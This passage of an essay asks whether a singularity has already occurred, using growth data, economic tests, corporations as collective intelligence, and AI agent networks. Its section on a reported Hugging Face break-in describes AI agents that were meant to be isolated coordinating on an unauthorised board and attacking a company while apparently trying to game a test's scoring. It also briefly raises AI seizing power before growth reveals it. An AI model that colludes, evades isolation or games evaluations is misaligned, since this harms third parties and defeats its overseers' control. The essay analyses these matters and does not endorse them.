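where x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a sets how sharply one replaces the other. When a = 1, the two simply add up. When a is very large, C is just the larger of the two, so the economy jumps to the faster curve the moment it overtakes the slower. When a is close to zero, the growth rate drifts from the old value to the new one over a very long time. The best fit gave a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and a = 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers competed with hunters for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other along.

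The second value implies, strangely, that the industrial mode did not overtake the farming mode until 2020. In Hanson's preferred model, the Industrial Revolution was therefore only half finished when people began to talk about the next singularity. Industry's true doubling time in this model is 6.3 years, a pace the world has yet to reach. Dividing 6.3 years by past speed-ups gives the next mode a doubling time of about two weeks.

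This version of the model predicts growth of about 5.5% a year at the crossover, the average of the two modes' rates. In normal years around 2020, the world economy grew by roughly 3%. Hanson's own test had already shown that the model was poor at predicting dates. Using only data up to 1900, it put the crossover at 2060. It also predicted that output would rise 22-fold over the century after 1900, while the simple sum of exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise. The actual rise was 37-fold.

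The forecast of another switch is even weaker, because it extrapolates from only two earlier ones. Hanson's dates for the next switch include 1976, 1996, 2032, 2067 and 2162, depending on what he assumes the eras have in common. In the May 2000 revision of the paper, he found it hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely within a century. In another version of the abstract, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change might come.

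The eras are also less well supported than they appear in the table. Hanson took his figures from DeLong, who had calculated early output from population estimates, so for most of history the series is just population expressed in other units. It has only two estimates from before 10,000 BC, so the steady growth rate for the whole hunting era comes from a line drawn through about three points.

*A note on historical economic growth* points out that fast modern growth could reflect either a new mode or one continuous acceleration, which would be the hyperbolic growth that von Foerster fitted to population. Hanson also tried a hyperbola, which missed the data by 10% on average, compared with under 2% for his own models. But his models had eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola needs about three, and a curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits better.

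Hanson suggests that a faster mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a threshold of size, density or technology. An economy could approach that threshold gradually and behave differently once past it. Nobody has measured such a threshold for industry, so the idea explains past switches to faster growth better than it predicts new ones.

### How sudden was the Industrial Revolution?

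Economic historians have argued for decades about whether growth accelerated suddenly in Britain, where industrialisation began. Traditional accounts placed the start of rapid growth in the 1760s and 1770s, the decades of James Watt's steam engine and the first cotton mills. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole compiled the first thorough national figures in *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*, published in 1962. They found no sudden acceleration in those decades, but growth sped up in the 1740s and again in the 1780s and 1790s. Their figures therefore still supported an industrial revolution, but one that began later than the traditional accounts had said.

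Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley had argued since the early 1980s that the British economy as a whole grew slowly throughout the Industrial Revolution, and they restated this view in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (1992). In Deane and Cole's earlier figures, income per head rose by about 1.6% a year between 1801 and 1831, or 61% over the thirty years. The revised estimates cut this to about 0.5% a year, or 17% over the same period.

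Much of the disagreement was about how to average growth across industries. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output grew by about 2,200% and iron output by 350%, while most other industries grew by between 40% and 200%. Estimates of total industrial growth therefore depend heavily on the weight given to cotton. An older index by Walther Hoffmann assumed that industries without records grew as fast as the average of the rest, which in effect doubled cotton's weight from 6% to 12%. If those weights apply to the starting year, cotton adds 132 percentage points to industrial growth at the lower weight and 264 at the higher one. Harley argued that historians had to give proper weight to the many unspectacular trades, despite the scanty evidence for them.

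Later work has mostly supported the slower estimates. *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1850* presents the first year-by-year series of British output for the period, and the series' long-run path broadly matches Crafts and Harley's. Much of the movement of workers from farming into industry, a change people associate with the Industrial Revolution, also happened before 1759, and so before the steam-powered factory.

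The Industrial Revolution was still real. British income per head grew by about 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, which was enough to more than double it. Nobody could have noticed that growth from one year to the next, because a bad harvest or a war could move incomes by several per cent.

The change looks sharper still when output is plotted at longer intervals. A doubling time of 900 years means growth of about 0.08% a year, and a doubling time of 15 years means about 4.7%. If the world moved from the first rate to the second over 250 years, the growth rate rose by an average of less than 0.02 percentage points a year. But on a chart of world output with one point every thousand years, the whole Industrial Revolution falls between two neighbouring points and looks like a sudden jump. DeLong estimates that output roughly doubled between AD 1 and 1000, then grew more than a thousandfold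 between 1000 and 2000.

The Industrial Revolution can fairly be called a break in growth because the economy after it differed so much from the economy before it, but the change was gradual and did not occur in any single year. Anyone asking whether growth has passed a threshold therefore has to specify the period over which they are measuring it. For growth to pass a threshold on one particular day, the process would have to be much faster than the Industrial Revolution.

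Cotton also shows that such a break would first appear in a single sector. Its output was doubling about every ten years while the economy around it barely grew. Hanson found a similar pattern in science, where the number of journals has doubled every 15 years since about 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. A new mode of growth can thus exist inside an old economy long before it affects total output. But Hanson also warns that most fast-growing sectors slow down as the size of the economy around them limits their growth.

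### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test in 2018 for whether the arrival of powerful AI would be slow or fast. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes it in full. The arrival is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. In a slow arrival, people would therefore live through several years of extraordinary growth before output began to double within a single year.

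AI Impacts, a research group, applied the same ratio to earlier history, looking for times when the economy doubled in n years without first having doubled in 4n years or less. It found only two. World output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less, though the records for that period are sparse.

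The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, so it counts as slow. This agrees with Hanson's finding that the world switched sharply to farming and smoothly to industry. Both calculations rely mostly on DeLong's estimates, however, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The classification does show that Christiano's test measures how much warning people get rather than how much changes. The Industrial Revolution multiplied the growth rate by 60 but still counts as slow, because each doubling prepared people for the next.

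The test can also make steady progress look sudden. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts at 1% of output and quadruples every year while the rest grows by 2% a year, total output grows by 5% in the first year, 13% in the second, 42% in the third and 115% in the fourth. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, because output more than doubles in the fourth year without completing a four-year doubling first. Yet the AI part grew at the same percentage rate throughout, and total growth accelerated only because that part became a larger share of output.

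### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, asked what economic data would show if a singularity were approaching. He put the threshold at economic growth of more than 20% a year, which is close to Christiano's four-year doubling.

Nordhaus began by arguing that cheaper computing need not speed up the economy, because computing cannot replace food, and making most goods still takes labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one thing with another when their relative prices change. If it is above one, people buy so much more of whatever gets cheaper that its share of their spending rises, and if it is below one, the share falls.

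He gave the example of computers, which made up about 2% of American consumption in 2000 and whose prices were falling by 10% a year relative to other goods. With an elasticity of 1.25, their share would grow by (1.25 − 1) × 10%, or 2.5% a year, and reach 2.6% after a decade, which is almost exactly what happened. With an elasticity of 0.75, the share would have shrunk to about 1.6%. If the first case continued long enough, the economy would consist almost entirely of computing and grow as fast as computing does. In the second case, computing would eventually become nearly free and nearly irrelevant to the economy, whose growth would depend on sectors such as haircuts and housing.

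The effect is stronger in production, because firms can use computers to make more computers. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant supply of labour, capital that becomes 10% more productive each year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth stayed within familiar limits for decades, then went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also grew explosively, even though nearly all income went to the owners of capital.

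The simulation suggested several signs to look for before growth itself took off. Nordhaus checked seven of them against American data.

| If a singularity were approaching | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Spending would shift to the goods whose prices fall fastest | A slight shift the other way |
| Productivity growth would rise | An average of 1.3% a year since 1949, drifting down |
| Capital would take a growing share of income | It did, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
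| Capital would get cheaper relative to wages at a rising pace | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 |
| Capital would grow much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly |
| Information would make up a growing share of capital | It did, with intellectual property rising from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 |
| Wage growth would rise | It fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 |

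Five of the seven tests were negative, and the two positive ones implied that a singularity was still far off. In the simulation, growth approached 20% a year once capital's share of income reached about 80%. If that share keeps rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital implied an even later date.

Some technologists, including Google's chief economist Hal Varian, had argued that official figures leave out much of the benefit people get from free Internet services. Nordhaus made a rough estimate from the time people spend online and found that counting this benefit would raise productivity growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year, which is too little to hide a break in growth.

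Nordhaus published a journal version in 2021, but the data in the 2015 paper end by 2014, before any of the AI systems that prompted the declarations of 2026. His results are therefore of little use for judging the present. His method is more useful, because it identifies what to measure. The most useful of his signs are probably capital's share of income and information's share of capital, which don't depend on statisticians measuring the quality of new products correctly. Heavy spending on data centres in recent years should have raised information's share of capital. A rise would be weak evidence on its own, though, because firms also build too much during booms.

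### The objection that output comes too late

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who also worked on the AI Impacts calculation, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that all such tests measure the wrong thing. Faster growth would come some time after the more capable AI that caused it, because firms have to design products around a new technology, test them, build factories and win customers. If people care about losing their ability to steer events, a capable system or its owners might take that away much sooner, for example by winning a political struggle. A country could also keep its best AI secret for military reasons, so that the economy never benefited from it.

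He supports this with the history of European empires. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and this was already hard to reverse. Yet the steam engine had not yet transformed anything, and world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Someone who watched only the growth figures would have missed one of the largest shifts of power in history.

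A commenter on the essay disputed the example. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already fast by ancient standards, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. On these numbers, the acceleration was visible in the leading country well before 1700, though not in the world total. Kokotajlo accepted part of this and said the Industrial Revolution now seemed to him weaker support for his view than he had thought.

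His argument from lags still holds after the exchange, because it doesn't depend on what happened in 1700. It implies that growth figures can establish that a break in growth has happened, but that slow growth cannot establish that people are still in control, which requires other tests. The objection doesn't support those who, like Stripe, cite growth as evidence that the singularity has begun.

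### Growth figures and Clark's scenario

World output grew by a little over 3% a year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace it doubles in about 23 years, more slowly than the 15 years Hanson gives for the industrial era. American output per hour worked rose by roughly 2% to 3% a year over the same period. That is faster than in the 2010s but no faster than between 1995 and 2004, when firms were adopting the Internet, and that surge faded. Statistical offices can't publish figures for the whole of 2026 until 2027, but growth would have to be six times its usual rate to meet Nordhaus's threshold, and a jump that large would be obvious before the final revisions.

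Even the most dramatic forecast of 2026, the scenario from Clark's lecture, falls short of the proposed tests. At its growth rate of 9% a year, the American economy would double in roughly eight years. Christiano's test requires the slower of its two doublings to take four years, and Nordhaus's threshold is 20% annual growth. If the scenario's $44 trillion figure for 2030 is in current dollars, about two of the nine percentage points would be inflation.

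Such growth would still be extraordinary for a rich country and, if it lasted, a clear break with the past century. But the scenario only describes what the economy might look like if AI brought about an industrial revolution within a few years, and provides no evidence that this will happen. According to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), Clark said that the number "sounds very outlandish, I know" and was based on the assumption that the technology would continue to improve. He added that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions.

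### What Stripe saw

Unlike Clark's scenario, Stripe's figures described things that had already happened. The company told Fortune that several of its measures had jumped in January and stayed high. Kahn reports that the number of companies formed through Atlas, a Stripe service that helps founders incorporate in Delaware, more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% from the year before, its largest increase ever. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median business from 2025 had earned at the same stage.

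The last of these large changes is the most interesting. If more people were founding companies merely because it had become easier, the typical new company should be weaker than before, but it is stronger. Because the figure is a median, a few very successful AI firms cannot account for the result.

Stripe itself offers one alternative explanation. It told investors in its letter that businesses using its services grow faster than the economy partly because of "selection effects", since innovative firms are more likely to choose Stripe. If it attracted a better set of new customers in 2026 than in 2025, their median revenue would rise even if no business did better than it otherwise would have. Its customer base is changing in that direction, as Stripe says the share of its revenue from AI and cryptocurrency companies is more than doubling each year.

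The doubling at Atlas may likewise reflect which service people use to incorporate as much as how often they incorporate. Atlas now handles more than a quarter of all Delaware incorporations, so it can still grow by taking business from law firms and rival services. AI programming tools could also shift business to Stripe, which has designed its products to be easy for such tools to use. A tool that sets up payments for a beginner may pick Stripe by default, adding a sign-up even though the business might have existed anyway.

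National figures avoid these problems, and they show a smaller change. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US Census Bureau data, which found that the number of one-person firms had risen by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. The institute credits AI agents, which let one person do work that used to require employees. That is plausible, but people also set up on their own when they cannot find a job or when an employer would rather hire them as contractors, and a count of firms does not separate these cases. American business formation also surged during the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021, and stayed high afterwards, but no new era of growth followed.

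Even if AI caused the whole increase, more firms need not mean much more output. If a former employee does the same work through a one-person company, the number of firms rises but output does not. Revenue can also overstate a firm's contribution to output. A start-up that sells an AI service may pay much of its income to the company whose model it uses, and only the value the start-up itself adds counts towards national output.

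Stripe's size limits how much its growth can add to world output. Payments through Stripe equal almost 2% of world output. If they grew by 40% in a year and every extra dollar represented new production, world output would rise by about 0.8%. The real contribution must be far smaller, because payments include money that firms pass on to their suppliers, and because some of the growth comes from businesses that switched from other payment companies.

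Very rapid growth may mean little for the economy. OpenRouter, a company that Stripe agreed to buy in August, passes requests from software developers to AI models. Stripe says the amount of text OpenRouter handles has been growing by 9% a week, which would be almost 90-fold in a year. Britain's cotton industry grew much more slowly, but it transformed the country because it kept growing for decades and became a large part of the economy.

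Stripe's figures are good evidence that AI is changing who starts companies and how. They could also be an early sign of a new mode of growth, which on Hanson's account would appear in one part of the economy before it affected the whole. In his illustration of the next switch, the first noticeable year raises the growth rate by only 6%, which would take 3% growth to about 3.2%. Economists could easily miss a change that small. But by his estimate, world output would be doubling every year within about three years of a noticeable change, so if such a switch began in 2026, the growth figures for 2029 should show it unmistakably.

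## Do corporations, the Internet and networks of software agents already count as superhuman intelligence?

A faster mode of growth would eventually show up in output figures, but Vinge did not define the singularity by output. What mattered to him was an intelligence greater than a person's, and he did not require it to sit inside one machine. Some writers conclude that the world passed this threshold long ago, because large organisations already do intellectual work that no individual could do. Their argument has two premises:

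1. A singularity requires only that an intelligence greater than any person's comes into existence.
2. Organisations and networks solve problems that no single person could solve.

Therefore, the singularity has already happened.

The second premise is hard to deny, but the conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that whatever solves more problems than a person is more intelligent than a person. The first premise is also weaker than Vinge's view. He thought superhuman intelligence would speed up progress and create still greater intelligences. An intelligence that surpassed people and left the world much as it was would satisfy the premise, but it wouldn't be what he had in mind.

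### The argument of 1998

An early version appeared on the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed using technology to overcome human limits. Sullivan (1998), in *Singularity*, started from Vinge's fiction, in which civilisations in a region called the High Beyond are better organised and so make goods that others can't make even when they understand them. Sullivan thought the West had the same advantage. Westerners were much like people elsewhere, but mass literacy, reliable contracts, trust and a working price system let them form companies that could take on projects "exceeding anyone's grasp".

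He pictured the market as an ocean of minds in which large structures form and dissolve. One formed to put people on the Moon and broke up when the cost became too high. He had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He conceded that the consciousness involved was not superhuman, since a human chief executive still made the decisions, but argued that those decisions drew on more processing than any person could do.

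Sullivan also thought that technology linking brains directly would change what it means to be human for the people involved. He thought it would change little above the level of the individual, because linked minds would do what companies already do, only more efficiently. He expected them to make corporate blunders too, since even a single brain produces slips of the tongue.

This argument leaves unclear when the threshold was crossed. Sullivan credited language, money, writing and law, and language alone is at least tens of thousands of years old. Any two people who can talk will solve some problems that neither could solve alone. If that is enough to count as superhuman intelligence, groups as small as a hunting party have qualified since language began. Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual, which is a demanding standard for a machine but very easy for a group to meet.

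### Corporations as slow AI

In a talk at a hackers' congress, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross (2017) called corporations very old, very slow AIs and said that artificial intelligence arrived "no earlier than 1553 and no later than 1844". The later date is the year Britain passed a law that let people register a company as a separate legal person for a fee.

Stross argues that corporations are artificial, have goals, and replace the people in them much as a body replaces its cells. Whatever a firm sells, it pursues revenue because it would fail without it. He compared this with the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. In his view, regulators keep corporations in check, but they often act too slowly and sometimes come to serve the industries they oversee.

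He rejected the singularity as an explanation of anything, called transhumanism a warmed-over Christian heresy, and did not conclude that the singularity had happened. He therefore supports something like the argument's second premise, but not its conclusion.

His comparison shows that an organisation can pursue aims that few of its members would choose. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to a similar essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, accepts this. It groups corporations and future AI systems with evolution, which optimises for reproductive fitness, as "non-human optimizers". But evolution also shows why optimising is different from intelligence in Good's sense, since it produced the eye over a vast number of generations but cannot answer a question about optics.

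Firms also don't last long. Stross said that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20. Wei's *The singularity already happened* responds to Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, which likens profit-seeking firms to an AI with a badly chosen goal. Wei suspects that most corporations die too young to carry out a long-term plan to destroy humanity. The pressure to make a profit outlives any particular firm, as one reply to Wei points out, but that pressure can't remember or plan.

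### Networks that might wake up

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four possible routes to superhuman intelligence, one of which is that large computer networks and their users might "wake up". Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for making people more capable by connecting them to computers and to one another. He thought this was probably easier than building an AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems when it produced the human brain. Of the projects he listed, he thought the Internet was advancing fastest.

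Vinge also claimed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He thought the singularity was still in the future, between 2005 and 2030, so he must have meant more by it than outperforming every unaided person. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different order. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might never reach a single human insight.

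In *The Global Superorganism*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2007) described global society as a network whose parts produce one another. In his view, this makes it a living system, and the market acts as its distributed control system. *The Global Brain FAQ* defines the global brain as the emerging intelligent network of all the people on the planet and the computers and links that connect them. No person, organisation or computer controls it.

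The market is the best example of intelligent-looking behaviour without a controller, and it is much older than the Internet. In *The Singularity is Already Here* (Resilience, 2018), the farming writer Gunnar Rundgren borrows an illustration from the economist Friedrich Hayek. When a raw material becomes scarce, its price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less of it, although hardly any of them know why it is scarce. Rundgren concludes that the market is the superintelligent algorithm and has taken over from human minds. He worries that nobody is accountable for outcomes that nobody decided.

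Prices coordinate more information than any planner could handle, but they only determine who gets how much of what. To get a theorem proved or a vaccine designed, someone in the market has to pay people who can do it. The global brain is a better candidate for superhuman intelligence because it includes those people. But that also makes the claim less interesting, since everyone on Earth taken together can do whatever the cleverest person can do, with or without an Internet.

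"Waking up" would have to mean something more, such as the network working on problems that none of its users or owners had set. Nobody has shown that the Internet does this. A brain also serves one body, whose cells mostly survive or die together, whereas the people on the Internet compete and sometimes fight wars.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways of surpassing human minds, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that can be split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't, just as people can do things that other animals can't.

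Organisations come closest to collective superintelligence. *Are corporations superintelligent* gives designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once as examples of what they can do. But according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom's definition requires a system to vastly outperform "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Today's firms and governments are current cognitive systems, so they cannot meet this standard. It would be fairer to compare them with the organisations of some fixed date. The scientists of 2026, taken together, would vastly outperform those of 1700, but they reached that level gradually.

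Organisations do worse on speed. No number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, because some steps have to wait for others. Computer scientists express this limit as Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence, and n workers divide the rest equally, they finish sooner than one worker by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

When s is 0.1, ten workers finish about five times as fast as one, a thousand finish just under ten times as fast, and no number of workers can exceed ten times. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the time workers spend talking to each other. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to consult each other, and a thousand people form about half a million. Managers and standard forms reduce this burden, but they also lose information.

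An organisation can even be slower than its members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can respond at once, but the company did its thinking months or years earlier, when it set up the procedures that put the employee there.

### Can a firm have a superhuman idea?

The main objection to the argument that corporations are already superintelligent is that adding people does not always improve the quality of the work. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, the transcript of a video, grants that SpaceX is a superintelligence in rocket design because it designs better rockets than any one engineer could, just as a calculator is a superintelligence in arithmetic. But a company that needed to win a strategy game would play only about as well as the best players it could hire. Arbital's *Corporations vs.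 superintelligences* similarly argues that corporations surpass individuals at work that many people can do in parallel, and elsewhere reach at most the level of a very able person.

A group can still ask everyone for an idea and choose the best one. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* uses a toy model to test how much this helps, assuming that the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve. For a standard bell curve, the average quality of the best idea rises with group size as follows:

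| People proposing one idea each | Best idea, in standard deviations above the average idea |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Going from a thousand people to a million adds less than going from one person to a hundred. The model favours large groups by assuming that they always recognise the best idea, but that idea is still one that a person had, however large the group.

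This objection has exceptions. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* mentions the wisdom of crowds, in which a group averages many separate estimates. The average can be more accurate than nearly all the guesses, and it may be a number that nobody proposed.

A more important exception is that people write ideas down and build on them. Einstein's general relativity relied on geometry that Bernhard Riemann had worked out some sixty years earlier. Every step was a human thought, but one person probably could not have taken them all. Given enough time, a collective can therefore produce results that look like the work of a higher-quality mind. It might even build such a mind, as AI companies are trying to do. Bostrom thought each of his three kinds of superintelligence could eventually produce the others.

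### Do organisations improve their own minds?

Good's intelligence explosion also requires each intelligence to produce a better one. A firm can reorganise, hire better staff and buy software, but it can do little to improve its employees' brains, and a new engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* also quotes the objection that organisations lack human versatility. A company that beat even the median person at everything people do, from proving theorems to composing music, would be unusual.

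Versatility seems to me the weaker of these points, in the sense that an organisation can hire a composer if it ever needs one.

 

The stronger reply is that science and markets do improve their own methods. Scientists invented journals, peer review, controlled trials and statistics, and each made later research more reliable. Firms copy competitors whose methods work, and those that fail to do so often go bankrupt. Sullivan meant this when he called firms "self-modifying".

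This feedback is real, but it has needed more people to sustain it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists can read only a small part of what their colleagues publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one described how each experiment on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, had been much harder than the last. The estimate is rough, because lists of great discoveries may include only a limited number of names per generation. But under both explanations, continued progress takes ever more effort, unlike in an intelligence explosion.

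According to the reading guide, people could copy digital minds exactly, edit them easily and perhaps let them share memories. A network of software agents might therefore improve its members in a way that no company can.

### AI models as social technologies

Before counting a network of software agents as an intelligence, one has to ask whether its members are agents at all. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, argued that large models are better understood less as agents than as a way for people to use information that other people have gathered. Shalizi, a co-author, had earlier called the Industrial Revolution the singularity.

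Their argument starts with older institutions. A price compresses many facts about production and demand into one number. Election results summarise opinions, and bureaucratic categories summarise populations. These summaries lose information, but they let millions of people coordinate. A large model likewise summarises a vast body of human text and images, and lets people rearrange it in new ways. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

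Farrell and colleagues describe people and other animals as agents that act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and form new goals. They argue that people easily mistake markets and states for such agents and are now making the same mistake about chatbots. If they are right, the argument that a singularity has already happened fails, because a market can coordinate more knowledge than any person holds without being an intelligence. New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) quotes Farrell's remark that this perspective "pushes Singularity thinking to one side".

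The article still treats AI as important. It compares AI's possible effects with those of print, markets and bureaucracies, and the later *AI as Social Technology* calls AI another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". The earlier article's weakest claim is that making models larger won't turn them into agents. Developers have since put models into programs that pursue a task over many steps, observe the results and change course. The article did allow that future systems might be more like agents. Two events in 2026 give some idea of what happens when many such systems interact.

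### Moltbook

In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. Within days, the site claimed about 1.5 million registered agents. Some posts discussed consciousness or set out the beliefs of an invented religion, and to many readers this looked like a machine society forming on its own.

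The number of agents was misleading. The security company Wiz examined the site's database and found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts, an average of about 88 each. Wiz also found that the site had no way to check whether an AI or a person had written a post.

David Holtz of Columbia University studied Moltbook's first three and a half days in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) and found that 93.5% of comments received no reply and about a third of messages were exact copies of a few templates. Agents that rarely answer one another are not solving problems collectively, however many there are.

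Moltbook shows that agents can fill a public forum with little human effort per post. It is poor evidence that the agents had goals of their own, because people set them up, could tell them what to write and could write posts themselves. The agents also depended on their owners to pay for the models and on Schlicht to run the site.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face is much better evidence of coordination. It took place from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

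That is nearly 60 messages and files per agent, all for a shared project. The agents became an organisation even though nobody had designed them as one. They cooperated without the contracts, wages and legal system that Sullivan's companies needed to get strangers to work together. They may have cooperated so readily because they were so alike, though that could also mean they had the same blind spots.

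METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked. No person told them to attack another company, so they chose the means themselves, but their goal of doing well on the test came from the people who set it. Stross's firms behave similarly when they lobby for weaker rules to make money. The incident doesn't show that the agents had a goal of their own, though an agent can do serious harm without one.

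Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI, which was supervising the test, found only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them, and in August it said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

The delay is troubling, but the outcome counts against the idea that the agents could maintain themselves. They depended on OpenAI for their computers and electricity, and nothing in METR's main findings suggests that they had secured their own supply of either or begun to design better successors. As for capability, human groups have broken into well-defended companies many times, but an organisation of this size had never before formed within days without anyone intending it.

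### How these systems do on the five tests

Corporations and markets plausibly contributed to the economic growth of the Industrial Revolution, but nobody has isolated a separate break in growth that began with the company or the Internet. Sullivan himself imagined an economist observing only a modest rise in national output while people dissolved into a pool of linked minds. Neither Moltbook nor the Hugging Face agents had any measurable effect on output.

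Organisations pass the capability test for work that people can divide among themselves, but fail it for practically all intellectual work, because on problems that can't be divided they are limited to the best thinking of their members. They would pass if the standard were lowered to "better than any individual", but that would put the threshold somewhere in prehistory and give it little to do with technology. The agents of July coordinated impressively, but on only one kind of task, so they were far from generally superior.

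The feedback test requires improvement without a growing amount of human effort. Science and markets improve their methods, but the number of scientists has also grown enormously. Software agents might one day improve without such growth, but the two cases of 2026 provide no evidence that they already do.

Failure of prediction is harder to judge. Stross said that when writing about life ten years ahead, he used to expect about 1% of it to be utterly unpredictable, but by 2017 he expected 5%. This is a novelist's impression, and it still leaves most of the future open to forecasting. Perhaps nobody understands the whole of a Boeing 747, but airlines can reliably predict that it will fly. Trading algorithms, which react to one another faster than people can follow, are harder to predict.

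Corporations and markets most clearly meet the test of irreversibility. Individual firms fail every day and governments can rewrite company law, but a world of more than eight billion people could not abandon large organisations and trade without mass starvation. This dependence grew gradually, with no set starting date, and did not require a superhuman mind. By contrast, OpenAI could contain its agents once it knew what they were doing, and closing Moltbook would not threaten anyone's food supply.

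## Do automated financial markets already run beyond human control?

OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. On a stock exchange, a price can collapse and recover in less than half a second, before any trader sees it move. Markets have worked at such speeds since the 2000s, so they are a good case for examining whether machines too fast for people to follow are also beyond their control.

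### How an automated market works

An exchange keeps an electronic list of offers to buy and sell, called the order book. A limit order sets the worst price a trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order takes the best price available at once. A program called the matching engine pairs buyers with sellers. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the engine on the Chicago exchange that trades futures on American share prices fills the best-priced orders first, and the earliest first when prices are equal.

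How far an order moves the price depends on how many other orders are waiting. Suppose buyers have offered to buy 100 shares at $10.00, another 100 at $9.95 and another 100 at $9.80. A market order to sell 50 shares trades at $10.00. An order to sell 250 uses up the first two offers and half of the last one, so the price falls 2%, to $9.80. Traders call a market liquid when large orders barely move the price.

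A trading algorithm is a program that decides when to send, change or cancel orders. Some carry out a decision a person has already made, for example by splitting a large sale into thousands of small ones. High-frequency traders also let programs choose what to buy and sell, and they often hold an asset for only a few seconds.

The following times come from two 2012 studies: *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* by Golub, Keane and Poon, and *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* by Johnson, Zhao and colleagues.

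| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| A specialised chip prepares a trade | 0.00074 |
| The Singapore Exchange responds to an order | under 0.09 |
| A signal crosses the Atlantic and returns by the fastest planned cable | just under 60 |
| A chess grandmaster realises that her king is in checkmate | 650 |
| A person notices a cue and physically reacts | about 1,000 |

A person needs a second to react. In that time, a program next to the Singapore Exchange's matching engine could send more than 11,000 orders, one after another, and get a response to each.

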